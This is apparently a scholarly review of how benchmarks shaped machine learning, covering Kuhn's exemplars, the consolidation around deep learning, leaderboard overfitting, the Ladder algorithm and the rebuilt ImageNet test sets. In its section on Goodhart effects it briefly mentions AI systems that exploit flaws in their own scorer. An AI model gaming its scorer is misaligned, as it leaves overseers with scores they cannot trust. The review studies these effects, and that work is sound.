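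Huygens had to see a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simpler ones. He applied an old solution to a new problem, whereas someone who tweaks an ImageNet system is still working on ImageNet. A closer parallel would be a biologist who wants to identify birds from recordings of their songs. She might turn each recording into a picture, with time on one axis and pitch on the other, and train a network designed for photographs to classify the pictures. She would have to see a sound as a kind of image, much as Bernoulli saw a tank of water as a kind of pendulum.

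Dotan and Milli say that researchers committed to a model-type try to increase both its precision and its scope, and they compare this to normal science. Tweaks mostly add precision. The bird-song network extends the model-type's scope, and most of what scientists learn from Kuhn's exemplars is how to make this kind of extension.

Donoho's remark about scripts is therefore weaker evidence for the exemplar reading than it first appears, although this depends largely on how we read "productively". A large system has far more settings than anyone could try. People who regularly pick worthwhile changes must have learned something that isn't written in the script, and that might be tacit knowledge in Kuhn's sense. Donoho expects people to concentrate on broad design choices while software works out the details.

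### Rival schools on the same task

An exemplar in Kuhn's sense belongs to one community, and rival schools learn from different exemplars. In DARPA's speech contests, however, a rule-based system and a statistical system took the same test. Since both schools could enter, the task can hardly have been the exemplar of either.

A defender of the exemplar reading can reply that researchers who accepted the metric had already changed schools. Koch and Peterson describe early AI as a collection of tribes that could not agree on what made a theory good. Some researchers wanted a theory to resemble the brain, some wanted it to resemble the mind, and others cared most about parsimony or mathematical form. A linguist in one of these tribes could dismiss a statistical speech recogniser because it explained nothing about language. Once both sides agreed to compare word error rates, that objection no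 longer affected which system was judged better.

The reply is right that something important changed, but the two schools now shared a value, and Kuhn listed values separately from exemplars. They could still learn from different solutions. Koch and Peterson report that decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and neural networks all had supporters in the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers judged all of them mainly by accuracy and did not have to agree on which approach was best, so a shared benchmark was evidently compatible with several schools.

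Dotan and Milli question whether such a test is neutral between schools. Some types of model do well with little data, but others overtake them when there is a lot. Suppose system A gets 80% of answers right after training on 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while system B gets 60% and 95%. A wins on a benchmark with 1,000 training examples, but B wins on one with a million. ImageNet's 2010 contest had 1,461,406 images, compared with 19,737 in PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest of the time. The larger set suited deep learning, so researchers who preferred other types of model could reasonably have asked for a different test.

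If Dotan and Milli are right, a benchmark can favour one school, which somewhat weakens the objection. But the benchmark favours that school through the conditions of the test, and members of the school still have to learn their methods elsewhere.

### One value with a fixed weight

Kuhn's 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five criteria that scientists use to judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning its power to lead to new findings. Kuhn held that scientists share these criteria but may interpret and weigh them differently. Copernicus's astronomy, for instance, needed fewer circles than Ptolemy's to explain the general motions of the planets, but it was no simpler to use for calculating a planet's position on a given night. Two competent astronomers who both valued simplicity could therefore still disagree.

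Researchers who rank systems on a leaderboard cannot choose how much each task counts, because even a benchmark with many parts has fixed weights. In *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on the culture of benchmarking, Campolo (2025) gives the example of GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. Its overall score is a plain average of the nine results, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. If a benchmark averaged just two tasks, a system that scored 90 on grammar and 60 on inference would beat one that scored 74 on both, by 75 to 74. A researcher who thought inference should count for 60% of the total would put the second system first, by 74 to 72, but could not change the official ranking.

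The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions and always combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who replaced the voters with scientific criteria. If his argument works, criteria such as accuracy and simplicity cannot determine which theory is best overall, even when everyone agrees how the theories rank on each one.

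Benchmarks avoid the difficulty only by giving up one of Arrow's assumptions. A leaderboard with one metric lets a single criterion decide the ranking, which violates his non-dictatorship condition. An average like GLUE's uses more information than Arrow allowed, since it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Such an average is justified only if a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another.

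*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* contains an objection to calling the criteria of science "values", because the word suggests that people choose them freely and can legitimately agree to disagree. Designers do choose a metric, but they can choose badly. Someone who uses word error rate to find the most useful recogniser can be wrong about which one that is.

A better defence is that Kuhn's essay is about the choice between an established theory and a newcomer. In normal science, a community's members do agree on what counts as a solution, and a fixed metric looks a lot like that agreement. The metric was also not always the only basis for evaluation. According to Koch and Peterson, Pat Langley, the first editor of machine learning's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations as well as scores. Papers of the period often plotted accuracy against the number of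 training examples, so systems that could learn from little data got credit for it.

This defence works for everyday research but not when a field has to choose between approaches. Kuhn thought differences in judgement were useful at such times because they spread the risk. Some scientists will back a new idea before the evidence favours it, and others will stop the field from dropping an old one too soon. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, largely because they were hard to train, but a small group kept working on them. If everyone had chosen methods by their benchmark scores at the time, there might have been nobody to build AlexNet.

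### A task that the funder chose

In Kuhn's account, paradigms grow out of achievements that other scientists admire, and a scientific community chooses problems that its paradigm gives it reason to think soluble. Kuhn warned that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles at all, because they may have no solution. In speech recognition, DARPA started with something it wanted and had to turn it into puzzles. It picked the problems, decided how to break them into tasks that researchers could attempt and measure, and paid for the work.

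But a practice can start as an imposition and later work like any other part of a science. Physics students don't choose exemplars such as the inclined plane either. Campolo draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who found that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis under political pressure rather than by preference. Campolo thinks benchmarking began in a similar way, in a field that its funders distrusted, but that discipline from outside can turn into motivation. His main evidence is Liberman's recollection of constant self-testing among speech researchers.

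Researchers also created some benchmarks themselves. When some of them published the ImageNet database in 2009, sceptics questioned the point of collecting thousands of kinds of object when systems could not recognise even one kind well. Dotan and Milli report that the ImageNet contest was only a "taster" event alongside PASCAL VOC for its first two years. It gained its great reputation after AlexNet won it, so researchers admired the solution before they admired the benchmark.

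Winning a competition does not guarantee admiration. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, just before AlexNet's victory, but none of these wins had nearly as much impact. Dotan and Milli suggest that ImageNet's size made the difference, because people expected success on such a large dataset to carry over to other problems. A funder can impose a puzzle and a metric, but it cannot make researchers treat a particular solution as a model for their own work. The fact that DARPA set its tasks is therefore a weak objection to reading benchmarks as exemplars, though it does support dividing a benchmark into parts.

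### Normal science or a truce

Koch and Peterson instead apply Kuhn to the curve of the best error rate on a benchmark task over time. They call its gradual fall "normal science" and take large drops as signs of major innovations. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical curve.

Kuhn defined normal science by what researchers agree on, which a curve of benchmark scores does not show. If the best error rate on a task fell from 20% to 15% over five years, the curve would be the same whether one community had steadily refined one method or two hostile schools had taken turns in the lead.

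Large drops in error rate do not match Kuhn's revolutions very well either. In a revolution, scientists change the standards by which they judge solutions, and the two sides may talk past each other. AlexNet beat its rivals by a standard that researchers on both sides had already accepted. Dotan and Milli could answer that the standards did change afterwards, as more researchers judged systems by their performance with huge amounts of data and computing power. But the leaderboard would not show that change, because its metric stayed the same.

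Campolo prefers the term "normalizing research". He argues that conflict has been usual in AI, from the long quarrel between symbolic systems and neural networks to more recent accusations of alchemy and snake oil. Benchmarks pacify these conflicts by letting researchers who accept the same benchmark set aside their theoretical disputes and compete for a better score. He agrees that this produces a kind of puzzle-solving, as in Kuhn's normal science, but he sees it as something researchers have to keep producing rather than a stage the field has reached.

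On this view, researchers who disagree can accept a benchmark's ranking without learning anything from the benchmark itself. The view also explains why they can replace a benchmark without changing their minds about anything. A paradigm gets into trouble when its puzzles resist solution for too long, whereas a benchmark stops being useful when systems get too good at it. Designers then make a harder one, and the ranking continues.

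Campolo offers his thesis as a hypothesis for others to develop and does not test it in his short commentary. Still, it fits the speech contests better than the exemplar reading does, because people who disagreed about the nature of language could all take part. It helps less to explain why so many researchers copied one particular solution after 2012, since a truce between schools gives them no reason to do so.

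### How to tell an exemplar from a yardstick

If researchers use a benchmark only to measure performance, two systems with equal scores should attract roughly equal followings. Donoho says that other designs that needed less computation and were easier to explain could have matched AlexNet's improvement, and that all the later systems might have built on one of them if somebody had entered it in 2012. He uses this to argue that deep learning was not special. It is also some evidence for exemplars, because it suggests that researchers followed a particular solution and not just a score.

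However, the same thing could have happened for more ordinary reasons. Companies had put billions of dollars into neural networks by the time the alternatives appeared. Donoho also suspects that researchers neglect decision trees, which often suit tabular data better, partly because the shared code for deep learning is more polished. People may stay with a solution because it is convenient, without having learned to see new problems as like the one it solved.

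Publication records could help to separate these explanations. If a winning system is an exemplar, the records should show researchers applying it to tasks with different data and metrics, and describing those tasks in terms borrowed from the original. If its influence ends with the leaderboard it won, the benchmark probably only measured performance. Comparing contests in which competitors publish their code with contests in which they keep it secret would also help. Organisers who allow secrecy may differ from the others in many ways, so the best evidence would come from a single contest that changed its rules on secrecy. If progress was just as fast under secrecy, the metric and the competition were responsible for most of it.

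A classroom experiment would test this more directly. One group of students would get a dataset, a metric and a written description of a successful method. A second group would get the same materials plus a working solution to study and alter. Both groups would then face a new problem on which the old script would not run. If the second group did better on the new problem, they would have learned something that the description left out, as Kuhn's physics students do. An advantage only on the original benchmark would mean that they had learned how to tweak a script.

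## What interviews and publication records show about consolidation

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking prepared machine learning for a takeover by deep learning. They checked the participants' story against interviews, archives, and counts of published papers.

Koch and Peterson's 45 interviewees include managers from DARPA and NIST who introduced formal evaluation, engineers who developed statistical methods at Bell Labs and BBN, researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple, and several critics of deep learning. Many leading figures of early AI had died, so Koch and Peterson interviewed people who had trained in those figures' groups. Interviews like these are good evidence of what people wanted and feared, but poor evidence of how many researchers worked on each topic, because nobody can reliably recall that.

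### Counting papers

Koch and Peterson used 90,000 papers that appeared at 14 AI research venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords associated with five approaches. Yearly counts vary by chance, so a rise from 40 papers to 50 may not reflect a real change in the publication rate. To find real changes, Koch and Peterson applied LiteRate, a statistical method that estimates the underlying rate, gives a range of plausible values for it, and marks the dates when it changed by more than chance would explain.

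The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, lists some that faded: boosting (which combines many weak rules into a strong one), support vector machines, Bayesian networks and Bayesian non-parametrics. They faded mainly as a share of the field, because AI publishing grows exponentially. If the field grew by 20% a year, an approach with constant output would lose half its share in about four years.

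The counts are good evidence that research consolidated around neural networks, and they date the change well. They are much weaker evidence that benchmarking caused the consolidation. The series starts in 1993, six years after DARPA's first speech contest, so it cannot be used to compare the field before and after benchmarks arrived.

Paper counts also measure what researchers publish rather than what people use. Koch and Peterson say millions of data scientists still use the older methods. Researchers may have published few new papers on support vector machines partly because these had become a standard tool, with little left to discover about them.

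### Fewer datasets for each task

In an earlier project, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied the benchmarks themselves. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use, and measured concentration in 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality. It is 0 when papers on a task use all its datasets equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. For $n$ datasets, where $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average, it is

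$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by $n/(n-1)$ to correct a bias in small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets, and 70 papers use one of them while 10 papers use each of the others. The average is 25 and the differences add up to 360, so $G = 360/800 = 0.45$, or 0.60 after the correction. The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60.

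After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the four-dataset example, that rise would take the favourite dataset from about 62 papers in 100 to 70, a moderate increase.

They also found that, in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets built for another task. ImageNet, for instance, was built for recognising and locating objects, and people now use it to test image generators. One of the researchers told AIhub that about 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use.

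These figures measure agreement about test material, and agreement about methods can occur without it. In language research the trend toward concentration was weaker, and its direction depended on how Koch and colleagues set up the statistical model, yet neural networks took over there too. The data also begin three years after AlexNet. Neural networks need large datasets, which only a few institutions can afford to build, so the concentration on a few datasets may have been a result of deep learning's success rather than a cause.

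### Who changed direction

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 scientists who published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they gave each scientist a "persistence" score from 0 to 100, based on how closely the scientist's new papers resembled their earlier ones. They then compared this score with the number of papers each scientist published and with how those papers ranked in citations at the same conference.

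After 2013, a scientist whose persistence was ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. The popularity of the topics explained only about a fifth of this difference in citations. Prolific authors and long-standing teams were the slowest to change direction. That resembles the resistance Kuhn expected from scientists who have invested heavily in an old paradigm. But prolific authors also had an ordinary reason not to change, since persistence kept their output up.

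The citation penalty is small and may not be causal. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar scientists, the persistent ones still published more, but the gap in citations shrank to about one percentile point and could easily have been due to chance.

The persistence score also does not show which topics people moved to. A researcher who kept working on neural networks counts as persistent, and one who left support vector machines for a topic unrelated to deep learning counts as adaptive. The evidence of a move into deep learning comes from conferences. Over the following decade, the topics at ICML and NeurIPS converged on those at ICLR, a conference that deep-learning researchers founded in 2013.

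The timing of the citation penalty makes AlexNet's victory look less like a sudden conversion. Neural-network papers multiplied soon after the contest, but the penalty for researchers who kept to their earlier lines of work was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew until 2022.

### What else changed around 2012

Koch and Peterson attribute the field's transformation to new hardware and data as well as benchmarks. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors, chips designed for video games, could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. ImageNet supplied a large dataset, which its makers could afford only by paying online workers very little. Other kinds of model could not use the chips or the data as fully.

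Companies soon invested too. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, and in 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, the designer of LeNet, to start an AI laboratory. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

These changes could explain most of the jump in 2013. A company that wanted better photo search would have noticed a method that worked much better than the rest, whether or not it had won a contest. Benchmarks had also been common for two decades while different approaches were popular at different times, so they clearly weren't enough to produce a monoculture. They may still have been necessary, or at least have sped up consolidation, because researchers using rival methods had already accepted the test that AlexNet won. Nobody can check this directly,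 since no comparable field had the chips, data and money but no benchmarks.

Sociology offers a partial contrast. In 2017, Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families competition to make predictions from social data. Koch and Peterson report that the machine-learning models of the time could not overcome the sparseness of the dataset, and that sociologists still have only limited consensus on how to explain social phenomena. A common task apparently does little to unite a field when no entry does well, though a single contest is hardly comparable to twenty years of contests.

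In a later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson describe benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Large neural networks were unusually good at raising accuracy scores. They were also opaque, which made it harder for other scientists to judge them by other means, so the field came to depend more on scores. The 2024 version put more weight on benchmarking as the earlier cause. Influence in both directions is more plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because benchmarking and deep learning would grow together whichever started first.

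Someone could run a better test with existing records by estimating publication rates separately for each task, then checking whether the older approaches faded sooner where researchers had already settled on one or two benchmarks. The tasks would need similar amounts of data, since otherwise the comparison might only show that neural networks do well with large datasets. Koch and Peterson pooled their 14 venues, so their published curves don't show whether this happened.

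### One metric, then one solution

Before 2012, the evidence fits a shared metric better than a shared paradigm. The main approaches were all reasonably competitive on accuracy, which left researchers free to choose between them on other grounds. Some had mathematical theories of what those grounds should be. In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" learning, which in its simplest form asks an algorithm to find a rule $f$ such that

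$$\Pr[R(f) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $R(f)$ is the rule's expected error on new cases, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Valiant also required the algorithm to succeed with limited examples and a reasonable amount of computing. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory instead linked accuracy on new cases to the simplicity of the model. A researcher could therefore accept the leaderboard and still prefer a method that ranked second.

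*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes machine learning as a field where "anything goes" and benchmarks are the only check on what researchers do. This overlooks peer review and theories such as Valiant's and Vapnik's, which were also checks before 2012.

After 2013, researchers had something much closer to a shared exemplar. A vice-president at the software company Nuance told Koch and Peterson, "Everyone's using the same technology from a modeling perspective," and said that only the data differed. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI, compared LeNet with its modern successors and found that the basic approach had changed little in 33 years, although the networks had become far larger.

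Researchers also carried successful designs to new problems, as Kuhn's physicists did with the pendulum. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) traces one such design back to machine translation. Translation researchers developed "attention", which lets a network weigh the relevance of each word in a sentence as it produces each word of the translation. Other researchers made attention the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google DeepMind then adapted it to predict the shapes of proteins in AlphaFold2, work that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised. The data and metrics changed at each step, so researchers were passing on a way of solving problems. Lotfi and colleagues chose a famous success, but it is the kind of extension we would expect from an exemplar rather than from a mere measure of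 performance.

Researchers still disagreed about standards after they had agreed on the solution. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers understood so little about why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking to methods one has theories about, while ignoring methods that work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Machine learning by then had a common metric and a dominant exemplar, but it lacked the agreement on standards found in Kuhn's normal science, since researchers still disputed whether a good result needed an explanation.

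### The price of a monoculture

Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and get a high yield but lose variety. If a paper needs a record score to get into a leading conference, the safest project is to improve the current best system slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees at least some gain, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

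The alleged drawbacks include systems that nobody can explain, heavy use of electricity, and huge datasets that companies gather in ways that compromise people's privacy. Researchers also have less reason to work on methods that learn from a few examples. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarking also helps to perpetuate avoidable injustices in AI research, including exploitation and marginalisation.

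The claim about small, safe gains needs a comparison that Koch and Peterson do not make. Scientists in many fields prefer incremental projects, and Bao and colleagues cite studies of grant review in which panels gave novel proposals lower scores. Caution is therefore common even without leaderboards. Blaming benchmarks would require evidence that machine-learning researchers are more cautious than other scientists, or that they became more cautious as benchmark scores became more important.

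The usual reply to the critics is that the monoculture worked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the ethical objections but still calls it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress. Koch and Peterson largely agree. They think the field made its most dramatic progress because it let outsiders set its goals, but they say no one can answer whether monocultures produce knowledge better or worse than basic science does.

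The reply is partly circular when "progress" means higher benchmark scores, but AlphaFold is a good answer to that objection. Biologists wanted to predict protein structures for their own reasons, and had run a contest on the problem every other year before DeepMind entered. AlphaFold gave people the structures they needed, but Koch and Peterson say that its success brought scientists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

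The monoculture also seems more complete in methods than in evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of how people assess AI systems, identifies six main approaches, one of which is benchmarking.

### Ideas before scores

Two position papers at ICML in 2026 called for giving less weight to scores. Lotfi and colleagues borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one use and later serves another. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Lotfi and colleagues argue that scientific ideas often become valuable in the same way, but only if somebody keeps them alive until conditions suit them.

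Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks put new approaches at a disadvantage, because they have to match the scores of established systems that have benefited from years of tuning. Neural machine translation, for example, existed in the 1990s but did not start to win on benchmarks until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they ask for several kinds of evaluation, protected venues for work that cannot be compared on a common scale, long-term funding, and training that encourages researchers to question the criteria by which others judge them.

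Their examples are ideas that eventually succeeded, and nobody has counted the unfashionable ideas that deserved to be dropped. Neural translation in the 1990s also lacked the computers and data it needed, so more lenient reviewing might only have led to more papers on systems that translated poorly. Another of their cases suggests that reviewers can recognise promise under the existing system. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, did not claim to make better images than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

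Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, wants researchers to start with a claim about how a system works, state what pattern (or "signature") they would see if it were true, and design an experiment to look for it. For example, the mixup technique trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and the idea is that this makes the network behave smoothly between examples. If so, as a blend changes gradually from a cat to a dog, the network's outputs should shift from "cat" to "dog" in roughly a straight line. A researcher can check this by plotting the outputs, without needing a record score or a large computer.

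The proposal would give smaller laboratories a better chance and produce explanations that a leaderboard cannot supply. Benchmarks would still help check whether an idea works outside the laboratory. But Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates the proposal with well-known papers that succeeded under present conditions, so the examples are weak evidence that the field suppresses such work. Reviewers would also have to agree on which ideas are clear and important. Early AI researchers couldn't agree on that, which is one reason DARPA turned to scores.

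Lotfi and colleagues think the case for change is stronger now that researchers want systems to be aligned, interpretable and safe as well as capable. They say intelligent behaviour has a ground truth independent of the evaluator, whereas people have to deliberate to work out what counts as aligned or safe. If so, the success of benchmarks at raising capability doesn't guarantee that they can improve alignment. The contrast is probably too sharp, since people also had to decide what counts as a good translation or a useful transcript. But speech researchers could at least compare a recogniser's output with a transcript that both rule-writers and statisticians accepted, and alignment researchers have no equally uncontroversial standard.

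## Whether scores survive competition, in theory and in replications

The speech contests could settle an argument only because both sides trusted the scores. Statisticians have long distrusted scores when researchers keep reusing a test set and design new systems based on earlier scores on it. This practice, called adaptive reuse, can produce systems that suit the particular items in the test set better than they suit the task. The standard advice is to keep test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers publish theirs online, as Moritz Hardt points out in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

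In theory, competition should have made the most popular benchmarks worthless within a few years. Researchers who later checked several of them found that the scores did not carry over to new data, but the rankings mostly did.

### Systems fixed in advance

Suppose a referee scores $k$ systems on $n$ test items, and the competitors finished every system before anyone saw those items. Each score is an average of $n$ independent results, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For one system, the chance that the measured error $\hat{R}$ differs from the true error $R$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ systems, the chance that at least one of them strays that far is at most $k$ times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the result as

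$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat{R}(f_i) - R(f_i)| > \varepsilon \text{ for some } i \le k\,\right] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

If we accept a chance of error $\delta$ and solve for the margin, we get

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one system, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of systems.

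The formula is also conservative. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) did a tighter calculation for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, assuming that every system has a true accuracy of 75.6%. They found that a referee could score 257,397 systems and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the system's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality would allow only about 550. So the number of entries alone poses little threat to a large test set, as long as nobody adjusts their entries in response to the scores.

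### What a competitor can do with the scores

Competitors react to their scores, and Blum and Hardt describe how one could raise a score without learning anything about the task. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no items, the competitor submits 1,000 lists of random answers and looks at their scores. Each list gets about half the answers right, and some do slightly better by luck. The competitor keeps the lists that scored above 50% and, for each item, submits the most common answer among them.

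Every list that survives matches the correct answers very slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list would score about 57% but would still get 50% on new items. That error of seven points exceeds the 2.3-point limit from the formula for fixed systems, and it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is much faster than a logarithm.

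The formula fails because the final list depended on the scores, so it was not one of a thousand systems that existed beforehand. A test with $n$ items has $n+1$ possible scores, so a competitor who responds differently to each one could have any of $(n+1)^{k-1}$ systems by round $k$, as Mania and colleagues count them. Putting that number into the formula in place of $k$ gives a margin of 68 points for a thousand rounds, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

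The effect is milder in real contests. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides the test data in two. One part determines the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other determines the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, which drew nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. It said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score.

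### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give competitors less feedback. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The referee chooses a step size $\eta$, say one percentage point.
2. A competitor submits a system, and the referee calculates its error on the hidden labels.
3. If the error is lower than the best published so far by more than $\eta$, the referee rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it as the new best.
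4. Otherwise the referee publishes the old best again and reveals nothing about the new system's score.

If the best published error is 20%, a competitor whose system gets 19.4% wrong sees 20% again. A system that gets 18.6% wrong moves the leaderboard to 19%. With one-point steps, the leaderboard can change only about a hundred times, however many systems people submit, so competitors can learn very little about the hidden labels. They would learn nothing from most of the random lists in the attack.

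Blum and Hardt ask only that the published best stay close to the true error of the best system so far. They prove that the gap is very likely to be at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

even if competitors adapt in any way they like. Leaving out the constant, this comes to about 12 points for a thousand submissions on 10,000 items, and 13 for a million. Those figures are far too loose to use as error margins. Their value is in showing how little the extra 999,000 submissions matter. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on $n$ with a randomised version.

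In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels, comparing the usual Kaggle scoring with a version of the Ladder that replaces the fixed step with a significance test. The Kaggle scores soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Because that contest had already shown little overfitting, this second test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, which leaves open whether such contests need it.

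*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that competitors can still badly overfit the Ladder's leaderboard when the test set is small. One person can also collect more feedback by using many accounts, and the referee then needs test data roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). The Ladder also hides small improvements, which Liberman thought were the main source of progress in speech recognition. DARPA's separate development set, on which researchers could check every small change, was a simpler answer to that problem.

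### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Adaptive reuse is one example of a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less closely linked to its goal once people or systems optimise the measure. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the effect, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

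In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so selecting for the measure partly selects for something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the extremal kind, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, a two-paragraph answer is often better than a one-line answer, but a fifty-page answer probably isn't better than the two-paragraph one.

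The causal kind arises when the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but learning to write longer answers does not make a system more informative. In the adversarial kind, somebody games the measure on purpose. Examples include the random-list attack and AI systems that exploit a flaw in their own scorer.

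*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to deal with, because we can calculate how much to discount a high score. Suppose 100 systems enter a contest. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the test adds noise that also has a standard deviation of one point. If both are normally distributed, the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about $2.5 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$ points better than average. Its expected true quality $G$, given a measured lead of $m$, is

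$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\,m = \frac{m}{2},$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the spread in quality and $\sigma_\xi$ is the spread of the noise. The winner is therefore really about 1.8 points better than average. Half of its apparent lead is luck, but the contest has still found a good system. (The truly best of the 100 would be about 2.5 points above average, so the referee has usually missed it.)

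The result depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among the top systems a higher score can go with lower quality.

On a test of 10,000 items, sampling noise gives the score of a system that is right 80% of the time a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If the true accuracies of the entrants have a standard deviation of five points, luck accounts for less than 1% of the winner's apparent lead. But if the leading systems have converged until their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, luck accounts for about half. A benchmark's ranking therefore becomes less trustworthy as systems converge,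 and is least trustworthy near saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

### The rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet to find out how much harm adaptive reuse had done. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired online workers as the original team had, and gave them the original instructions. They then ran existing systems on 10,000 of the new images.

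Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the system that scored best on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten kinds of object, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

They considered three explanations. Random variation in the new images was too small, since on a set of this size it should rarely shift a score by more than a point. Adaptive reuse could have inflated the old scores. Or the new images might differ systematically from the old ones, despite all the care. To choose between the last two, they compared earlier systems with later ones. Later systems had many more years of feedback behind them, so if adaptive reuse were to blame they should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose slightly less.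 On ImageNet the relation was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points, so each point that researchers gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also found that they could get back nearly all the lost accuracy by using only the easiest images they had collected. They concluded that the new test was a little harder, and that the systems coped badly with even that small change.

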